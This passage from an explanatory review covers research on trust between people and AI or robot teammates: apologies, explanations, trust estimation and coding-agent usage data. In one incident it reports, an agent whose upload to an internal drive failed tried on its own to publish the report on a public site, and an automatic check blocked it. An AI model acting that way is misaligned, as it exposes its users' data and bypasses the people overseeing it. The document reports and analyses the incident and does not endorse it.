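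That would let people identify a fragile team without waiting for an accident. But Lematta and colleagues picked these two teams because one had responded well to the loss of vision and the other badly. Any two teams will differ in many respects, and comparing only one of each kind can't show which differences matter. Both problems also affected the vehicles, so they don't show how people respond when an AI teammate's judgement fails.

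An experiment with 22 newly formed teams in a similar ground-vehicle task provides somewhat broader evidence. Every team held a briefing before each of its six missions. Teams whose members contributed more equally to the briefings tended to perform better and to be more resilient. The total amount of communication was largely unrelated to either. When everyone speaks, members may learn more about the plan, which would improve their shared mental model, or about one another, which would improve their partner models. Teams that already work well together may also find it easier to give everyone a turn.

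## Experiments on restoring trust after a failure

After a failure, a drone crew usually has to keep working with the software pilot that caused it. Suppose the aircraft leaves a target before the photographer has taken her picture. She may conclude that the pilot is less skilled than she thought, or discover a kind of error she didn't know about, such as turning early in a tailwind. Or she may suspect that the software prioritizes saving fuel over getting the picture.

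Each conclusion requires a different repair. If she doubts the pilot's ability, she needs to see it perform well. Under the Beta formula, someone whose estimate is 0.75 needs three successes to make up for one failure, or seven or eight if a failure counts two and a half times as much as a success. If the pilot has a particular weakness, such as tailwinds, she can't learn about it from good passes in calm air, but she can from a one-sentence explanation. If she doubts its aims, she needs it to make a commitment, such as not leaving until she confirms the picture, and then she needs to see it keep that commitment.

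Researchers often sort these doubts using a model of trust between people that distinguishes ability, integrity and benevolence. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues describe in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) how Lee and See adapted these for machines as performance, process and purpose. Process concerns how well the system suits the situation and the user's goals. Purpose concerns what the system's designers intended, so doubting a machine's purpose partly means doubting the people who built it.

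Most experiments test whether a few spoken or written sentences can restore trust. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as the usual strategies. Researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations work by informing people. Of the two, only an explanation would improve a partner model, since forgiving the pilot doesn't help the photographer predict its next turn.

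### An apology for bad advice

Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested an apology on 64 civilians and 65 military personnel. Participants watched videos of two house searches, filmed from the searcher's point of view. In each house, a small drone flew ahead and reported whether it had detected danger on each of three floors. Its first report was correct. On the second floor it gave the all-clear, but the searcher then encountered a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode.

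The drone then apologised to half of the participants for putting them in danger and attributed the error to a faulty camera or camera signal. It said nothing to the other half. In one of the two houses, the drone also stated how certain it was, for example 70 per cent for the mistaken all-clear. Participants rated their trust three times on a six-point scale.

| Average trust | Before the error | After the error | After the third report |
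|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 |
| Military personnel | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 |

Among civilians, trust recovered by 0.80 points with the apology and 0.34 without it, a statistically significant difference. Among military personnel, the apology had no significant effect. Some said afterwards that colleagues might say "I was wrong" but would rarely say "I am sorry". Kox and colleagues conclude that an agent's manners should suit the organisation it works in. The advice is sensible, but they analysed the two samples separately, and a significant result in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

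Stating the level of certainty also helped. Civilians trusted both drones about equally before the error, but afterwards their trust was 0.43 points higher in the one that had given percentages. A stated certainty of 70 per cent implies three errors in ten, so a single error contradicts people's partner model less. Military personnel also trusted this drone slightly more overall, but the drop in their trust after the error was not significantly smaller.

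The experiment measured these effects over only about five minutes of video, and participants gave their last rating before they knew whether the third report was right. They also made no decisions, so the experiment does not show whether an apology changes how much people rely on an agent.

### When a robot refuses to help

An agent can also damage trust by doing what it was designed to do. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game for about 20 minutes, in which they could put out some fires alone but needed a robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help and came 30 seconds later. The player could not see that it was helping someone leave the building. The robot told half of the players only "I'm busy" and explained to the others that it had to help someone evacuate first.

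| Average trust (1 to 10) | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust, but by the end of the game, about ten minutes later, players who had received it trusted the robot significantly more than those who had not. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal first and weigh the reasons later. Another possibility is that the explanation led players to expect the robot to help unless someone was in greater need, and they saw this expectation confirmed each time it came when they called.

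A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives much weaker support. Scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 without the explanation and from 72.2 to 66.4 with it. Webb and colleagues note that only the drop without the explanation was statistically significant, but the two drops differ by only 0.6 points. The curt message may also have offended players, in which case part of the explanation's advantage came from politeness.

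Explaining a choice can confirm a person's doubts. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a partner led people into a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired people's views of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but explaining the choice repaired only their view of its ability. The results were similar for human and robot partners.

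In the firefighting game, by contrast, ratings of the robot's integrity rose after it explained its choice. That robot had left the player to help someone in greater need, while the other partner had accepted a danger to the person it was working with. Both explanations made the partner easier to predict, but people have good reason to trust a partner less when they learn that it will put the mission above their safety.

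### Repeated failures

An apology may become less persuasive with repetition, and a third one for the same mistake probably won't work. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert studied repeated mistakes in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, in which 400 online participants worked with a simulated warehouse robot to load ten boxes. The robot made three mistakes, and after each one it apologised, denied responsibility or promised to do better. Apologies and denials worked better on people who believed more strongly that the robot had conscious experiences.

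Webb and colleagues summarise another of their experiments with repeated mistakes, in which none of the four usual strategies fully repaired people's view of the robot's integrity or brought trust back to its original level. The next mistake may have come too soon, since the explanation in the firefighting game took several more fires to show its benefit. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports from earlier studies that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate. It adds that a broken promise reduces trust more than a failure that follows a simpler repair. This makes sense, because a broken promise gives people reason to doubt both the robot's ability and what it says.

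Lower trust may also be the right outcome. A robot that makes three mistakes with ten boxes is right 70 per cent of the time. If people began by expecting almost perfect work, a repair that restored their original trust would make them trust the robot too much.

Actions may restore trust better than words do. In *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), a robot repeatedly violated people's trust and gave a repair message each time. Compensation was the most effective strategy, increasing trust and willingness to work with the robot again. A drone pilot could compensate by offering another pass over the target, which would also give the photographer a second chance at her picture.

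A meta-analysis described by the University of Michigan School of Information combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. It found that strategies for repairing trust had only a small overall effect compared with no repair, and that apologies and explanations worked best.

### Trust that an agent has not earned

Even a small effect can do harm if it goes in the wrong direction. The apology in Kox and colleagues' experiment raised the civilians' trust in the drone, although the drone had not improved and they had seen no new evidence that it could detect danger. If anything, the faulty camera was a reason to doubt the next all-clear, unless they assumed that the fault was a one-off.

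Other cues can have the same effect. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* describes an experiment on trust after an AI system failed in an online health consultation. Trust recovered more when the system seemed more human (4.03 compared with 3.72) and when it offered emotional support instead of information (3.98 compared with 3.77). A patient cannot judge from either cue how accurate the next answer will be. The effects were small, but a company could add these features much more easily than it could improve its system's accuracy.

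Kox and colleagues acknowledge that human-like behaviour may win trust a machine doesn't deserve, but say the aim is to correct trust rather than maximise it. They argue that people often expect machines to be almost infallible and then lose too much trust after one error, so an apology can bring trust closer to what the machine deserves. This defence works only if the machine is better than people believe after the error, which an agent that apologises after every error, whatever its record, can't guarantee.

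Webb and colleagues argue that quick repairs are useful in emergencies, when people may have to work with a robot they have never used before and have no time to rebuild trust through long experience. A short-term repair may keep the team working together until the mission ends. It also gives people a chance to see whether the robot improves, provided they keep checking.

An experiment could test whether an apology is a good way to repair trust by having half of the robots improve afterwards while the other half go on making the same mistake. A good repair would help people return to the robots that had improved without making them slower to give up on the others.

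### How a failure changes the person

Failures can also change how well the person cooperates. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, had 54 people move boxes out of a simulated house with a robot. Either partner could carry a light box alone, or a medium box very slowly, but a heavy box needed both. Everyone played twice, and for half of the participants the robot began to fail in the second game, breaking eight boxes, putting four in the wrong place and collecting three out of order.

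| Average, first game → second game | Robot kept working well | Robot failed in second game |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (1 to 5) | 4.15 → 4.02 | 4.15 → 1.44 |
| Person's rating of their own trustworthiness | 48 → 59 | 46 → 31 |
| Seconds to respond to the robot's call for help | 12.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 30.4 |
| Calls to the robot for help | 6.2 → 6.5 | 7.0 → 4.9 |

The effects on trust, self-rated trustworthiness and response time were statistically significant, but the effect on calls for help was not. Response times varied widely when the robot failed, so a few people who largely ignored the robot may account for much of the average response time.

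Centeio Jorge and colleagues interpret slower help as lower trustworthiness but acknowledge some of the changes may reflect efficiency. If the robot is likely to drop the next box, a person may help the team more by carrying light boxes alone. Few participants broke boxes as a strategy, although doing so let them skip a box without losing the bonus for the next one.

Whatever the reason, the robot's model of its partner would now be out of date. A robot whose model predicted help within 15 seconds would wait twice as long. If the model attributed the delay to the person being slow or unskilled, it would be wrong, because the robot had caused the problem.

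In her Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge (2026) examines how an agent should assess its human partner. She calls an agent's reasoning about a person's trustworthiness "artificial trust". This reasoning has to cover both competence and willingness, since someone who can do a task may still choose not to. People often weigh the reward for a task against the time and effort it takes, so their willingness can change from one task to the next.

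Willingness is hard to infer from behaviour, and she suggests that agents could ask people directly. In one of her studies, people wanted a robot to consider their preferences, but only in non-critical work. When the work was urgent or the stakes were high, efficiency mattered most to them.

She also warns that a machine's distrust could harm people or undermine their autonomy, and that people and machines could come to distrust each other. The box experiment suggests how this might happen. After the robot fails, the person responds more slowly, the robot stops asking for help, and the person has fewer chances to see that it has improved.

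### Estimating trust during work

To repair trust at the right moment, a machine has to detect when trust has fallen. Repeated questionnaires would interrupt people, but the machine can observe their behaviour instead. In Daronnat and colleagues' missile game, for example, players who trusted an agent less spent more time correcting its aim. In the experiment reported in Webb and Hunt's *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), 22 people each searched a large room with two robots. Changes in trust were correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most.

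Because behaviour can change without any change in trust, for example when people are busy, researchers have added physiological signals.

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, had 12 people supervise simulated systems that looked for troop movements in satellite data. Each person worked with a different system on each of four days. Two of the systems were right 67 per cent of the time and two 84 per cent. People could accept a classification or open the data and check it. They rated their trust on a slider every 45 seconds, which gave 2,304 ratings.

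Sensors recorded participants' heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements and brain activity. The software recorded how often they checked the system's answers and agreed with them. A statistical model estimated the trust ratings from these measurements and from questionnaires about personality and background.

| What the model had to estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratings used to build it | Accounted for 83% of the variation |
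| Ratings from other trials by the same people | Accounted for 64% of the variation |
| Ratings by people it had no data on | Less accurate, but no figure given |

The model's typical error in estimating trust was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the other trials by the same people. This is useful for a team that works together often, because the model can learn from earlier sessions, but it does not show that a machine could estimate a stranger's trust.

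Even the 64 per cent figure may partly reflect the model's ability to identify individuals. Some participants always gave high ratings and others always gave low ones. With only 12 people, their questionnaire answers could help the model tell them apart and estimate each person's usual rating. Comparing the model with a rule that always predicts a person's average rating would show how much the sensors add.

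In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) built a separate model to predict trust for each of their ten participants, which avoided the problem of differences between people. They recorded brain activity through 62 electrodes while participants supervised a simulated robot arm that placed blocks with either 90 or 30 per cent accuracy. Measures of how activity in different brain regions rose and fell together generally predicted trust better than the strength of the signals did. But each model applies to only one person, so a new user would first have to provide their own data.

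Few people would wear all this equipment at work. Rindfuss and colleagues suggest that future systems might need only one or two sensors. Guo and Yang's model needed no sensors, but it needed some trust ratings from each new person.

### Enough trust for the situation

A machine cannot judge from an estimate of trust alone whether that trust is too low. Research on repair usually aims to restore trust to its level before the failure. Webb and Hunt instead propose "trust satisficing", which means maintaining enough trust for the task at hand. The amount needed changes during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs less trust than an unreliable drone flying near civilians.

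The difference matters in the example of the analyst and her AI agent. Suppose she initially knows that the agent is right on 80 per cent of pictures, but a run of bad luck lowers her estimate to 70 per cent. If she should accept any answer that is at least 65 per cent likely to be right, she still trusts the agent enough without repair. If mistakes are so serious that the threshold is 85 per cent, she should study the pictures herself even after her trust is fully restored. Repair changes her decision only if the threshold is between 70 and 80 per cent.

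Webb and Hunt's framework therefore includes ways to lower trust as well as repair it. A robot can warn people that a task may be too hard for it. The team can also reduce how much trust it needs by giving a person more control, for example by having someone steer the drone when civilians are near. Each robot would keep one model of how much its teammates trust it and another of how much it should trust them. If people delegated fewer tasks to it or overrode it more often, it would infer that their trust had fallen.

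This approach deals with unearned trust better than repair alone, but it does not eliminate the problem. If a mission requires more trust than the robot's reliability justifies, raising people's trust to the required level would be a mistake. The robot therefore has to compare people's trust with its own reliability as well as with the needs of the mission.

The framework is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that the whole cycle of measuring trust and responding to it improves a team's work. Measurement may be the weakest part. In the analyst's case, the machine would have to detect a fall in trust of 0.10, but Rindfuss and colleagues' model was typically off by 0.13, even for people whose data had been used to train it.

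## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted only minutes or hours. The agent usually behaved the same way throughout unless an experimenter made it fail, and people who relied on it wrongly lost a few points or cents.

At work, people choose which tasks to hand over, developers update the agent, and users who find it useless abandon it. Over months, a partner model can improve or go out of date, and observing systems in use can show these changes. However, nobody holds the agent's reliability constant, so such observations can't isolate the effect of prediction as an experiment can.

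### What kinds of team researchers have studied

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 peer-reviewed studies with human participants, published between 2015 and 2025. The reviewers classified each study under one main topic. Performance was the most common, with 24 studies, followed by trust with 15, while communication had only 8. They counted resilience as part of performance, not as a separate category.

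Games and entertainment accounted for 19 per cent of the studies, aviation and defence for 12, emergency response for 11 and healthcare for 9. Kargarnovin and colleagues see a shift since 2020 towards high-stakes work. But they classified studies by task setting or intended use, so an experiment in which students fly a simulated drone counts as defence. The percentages therefore don't show how often researchers observed people at work.

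The review also did not formally assess the quality of the studies, because their methods varied too much for a single scoring system. A small game experiment therefore counts for as much as a large trial, and a topic with many studies may still have weak evidence. The review calls for research that follows teams over time and in their working context.

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) analysed 54 experiments from 53 papers. Two took place in an educational setting, such as a university course, and the other 52 in experimental set-ups, simulations or games. Most teams paired one person with one AI system.

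Hughes and Habli then sorted the teams by how members depended on one another, divided roles, led and communicated. In the largest group, 18 studies, the AI system recommended and a person decided, like the analyst with her pictures. Another 11 studies had teams of three or more with different roles, like the drone crew. In four, a person and an AI agent did the same job side by side, such as scoring goals in a video game. Hughes and Habli argue that findings are unlikely to carry over between types that have little in common. A rule for when to accept a recommendation doesn't help a player who can't veto her teammate's shot.

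The search required the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it will have missed papers on "human-autonomy teams", including much of the drone research. Large crews may be more common in the literature than in these counts.

A person and a coding agent together resemble a type of team that appeared in only six of the experiments. In these teams, one person and one AI agent have different roles and work back and forth, with the person leading.

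### Approval and interruption

A coding agent is a program, based on a language model, that reads files, edits code and runs commands for its user. The AI company Anthropic makes one called Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch to automatic approval. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that both automatic approval and interruption became more common with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. More experienced users interrupted it in about 9 per cent.

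Anthropic explains that beginners check each action before the agent takes it, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A better model of the agent's behaviour would produce this difference, since users would know when to watch the agent closely.

The switch to automatic approval could also explain the rise in interruptions by itself. Users who approve every action can redirect the agent by refusing one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Suppose that users at every level of experience interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each action and 21 per cent when approval is automatic. If 20 per cent of turns have automatic approval, the overall rate is 5 per cent, and if 40 per cent do, it is 9 per cent. These rates are invented, but they reproduce the reported rise without assuming that users learn anything about the agent. Separate interruption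 rates for the two modes would show whether experience also has an effect.

Heavy users also differ from beginners in other ways. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published them, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. They probably had more use for the agent from the start, and many people who found it disappointing would have stopped using it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

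The evidence on whether people supervise hard tasks more closely is mixed. In Claude Code, users interrupted more often as tasks became more complex. But in software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Well-calibrated trust might lead people to supervise more where errors are more likely, though a complex task can have too many steps for anyone to approve each one. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

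### Prediction, habit or a better agent

Users may let an agent do more because they can predict it better, because approving has become a habit, or because the agent has improved. A more reliable agent needs less correction even from users who can't predict its errors. Anthropic's figures for its own staff fit this last explanation. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

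The longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out, so better models may not be the whole explanation. Anthropic suggests that experienced users were gradually building trust and attempting more ambitious work. But this growth describes only the longest one in a thousand turns, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

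Data on how people use Claude Code give more direct evidence of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of requests to take a single action but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed. Most single actions are harmless, so a high approval rate may be appropriate, but Anthropic suspects that many people click without reading.

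The company tested this with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This decline looks like habit, but a crude partner model would also produce it. Under the Beta formula, someone who starts with the analyst's initial estimate of 0.5 reaches 0.96 after 50 harmless requests. If she keeps only one estimate for all requests, she has good reason to stop checking. To catch the dangerous command, she would need to base her trust on the particular action, which requires reading the request.

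The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to click. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing the requests with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that people review requests badly.

On 14 August 2026, this automatic check became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Users who kept the new setting relied more on the agent's unsupervised work, whether or not they trusted it more. Later figures on automatic approval will therefore be hard to compare with earlier ones.

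None of these figures measure how users felt about the agent. A user may approve every request because she trusts the agent or because she is tired of being asked. Either motive could also explain why about a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Kargarnovin and colleagues summarise two experiments showing that attitude and behaviour can diverge. In one, people under time pressure relied on an AI system's suggestions even though they judged the system less useful. In the other, recommendations made a task easier and faster, but users could still prefer to work manually. Comparing coding-agent users' trust ratings with their approval records would show how often the same happens at work.

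### A failed upload

Usage figures also don't show what happens in a particular failure. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

A user who had often seen the agent upload reports to the drive would have a good habit model of it, but that model would not cover a failed upload. Expecting the agent to act like a human colleague could be just as misleading. A colleague would probably realise that a report meant for an internal drive should not become public, whereas the agent looked for another place that would accept the file. The user needed a short message saying that the upload had failed and asking where else the report could go, but that question came only after the check had been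 triggered.

One case can show that an agent may respond to a minor fault with a far more serious mistake without consulting anyone, but not how often this happens. Anthropic does not report what the user expected, so the case also can't show whether a better partner model would have helped. The company chose the example to illustrate the value of its check, and a failure that the check missed would not have done that.

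### Recovering from trouble

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used a language model to classify, from the transcripts, who had made each decision. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

The model also rated each user's apparent knowledge of the task on a five-point scale. It identified sessions with problems such as a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user. "Verified success" required evidence such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation.

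| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Agent's words per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | about 80% |

Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of their troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. The differences in success remained when Anthropic compared sessions matched by type of work, value, month and subject.

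These results fit the idea that knowledge helps a team recover, but this knowledge is mainly about the task. An accountant who knows the rules for reconciling accounts can see that a script breaks them, even if she doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. The model did not rate how well users could predict the agent.

Part of the relationship may also come from how the model rated expertise, which depended partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round. A user who rescued a session by correcting the agent could therefore get a higher rating because of the rescue itself. Rating expertise only from the part of the session before the trouble began would avoid this.

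### Clarification in everyday conversations

A user and an agent can prevent some trouble by checking that they understand each other. Researchers call the process of building common ground "grounding". In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied it in logs of conversations with language models from WildChat and Bing Chat. They compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant.

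GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn by its function. A clarification resolves a doubt about what someone meant, while a follow-up builds on something both sides have understood.

| | Language model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User's turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant's turns that give more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |
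| Users' follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that language models sought clarification a third as often as humans, but the humans in that comparison were the models' own users. Human assistants sought clarification as seldom as the models did, so the logs are not evidence that a person in the model's place would have asked for it more often. The models differed much more from human assistants in their follow-ups and excess information. In the terms used for drone crews, the models pushed a lot of information and pulled very little.

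Users' corrections and rephrasings also made up a larger share of their turns when the assistant was a language model (23 per cent) than when it was a person (7 per cent). The tasks differed, however, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that this makes direct comparisons difficult. Users with vaguer requests, for example, will have more to correct whether a model or a person answers.

Early misunderstandings seemed to predict later ones. In WildChat, the probability that a turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 when the previous turn had dealt with one. In Bing Chat, the probabilities were 0.08 and 0.32.

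These comparisons use the first turn as the baseline, but little can have gone wrong by then. A fairer baseline would be the second turn of conversations that had started well. If the rate there were also about 0.30, an early misunderstanding would not predict another. Even a real difference in rates would not show that one misunderstanding causes the next, since a difficult request could cause both.

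Shaikh and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the user would respond to the answer by building on it, clarifying something or correcting a misunderstanding. This simple partner model was not very accurate, scoring 0.61 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

They then used such forecasts to pick 1,740 opening messages for a test, only some of which called for a question. The language models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, averaged 23 per cent, below the 33 per cent that random choices would have scored. The models did well when no question was needed (96 per cent) but almost never asked one when it was (2 per cent). When the researchers used a forecast to decide whether a small model should ask, the model's score rose to 54 per cent.

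That improvement shows a model can ask more questions when something prompts it to. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts identify the right moments to ask, because the test used similar forecasts to determine which messages called for a question. No users took part in the test, so it can't show whether the extra questions would have saved them any corrections.

More recent agents do ask questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous. These figures can't be compared with the 2 per cent in the chat logs, because one turn in Claude Code can involve many actions and its users have different tasks.

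Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When users interrupted the agent, they did so 32 per cent of the time to correct it or supply missing technical context. In those cases the user had to notice what information the agent was missing and provide it without being asked.
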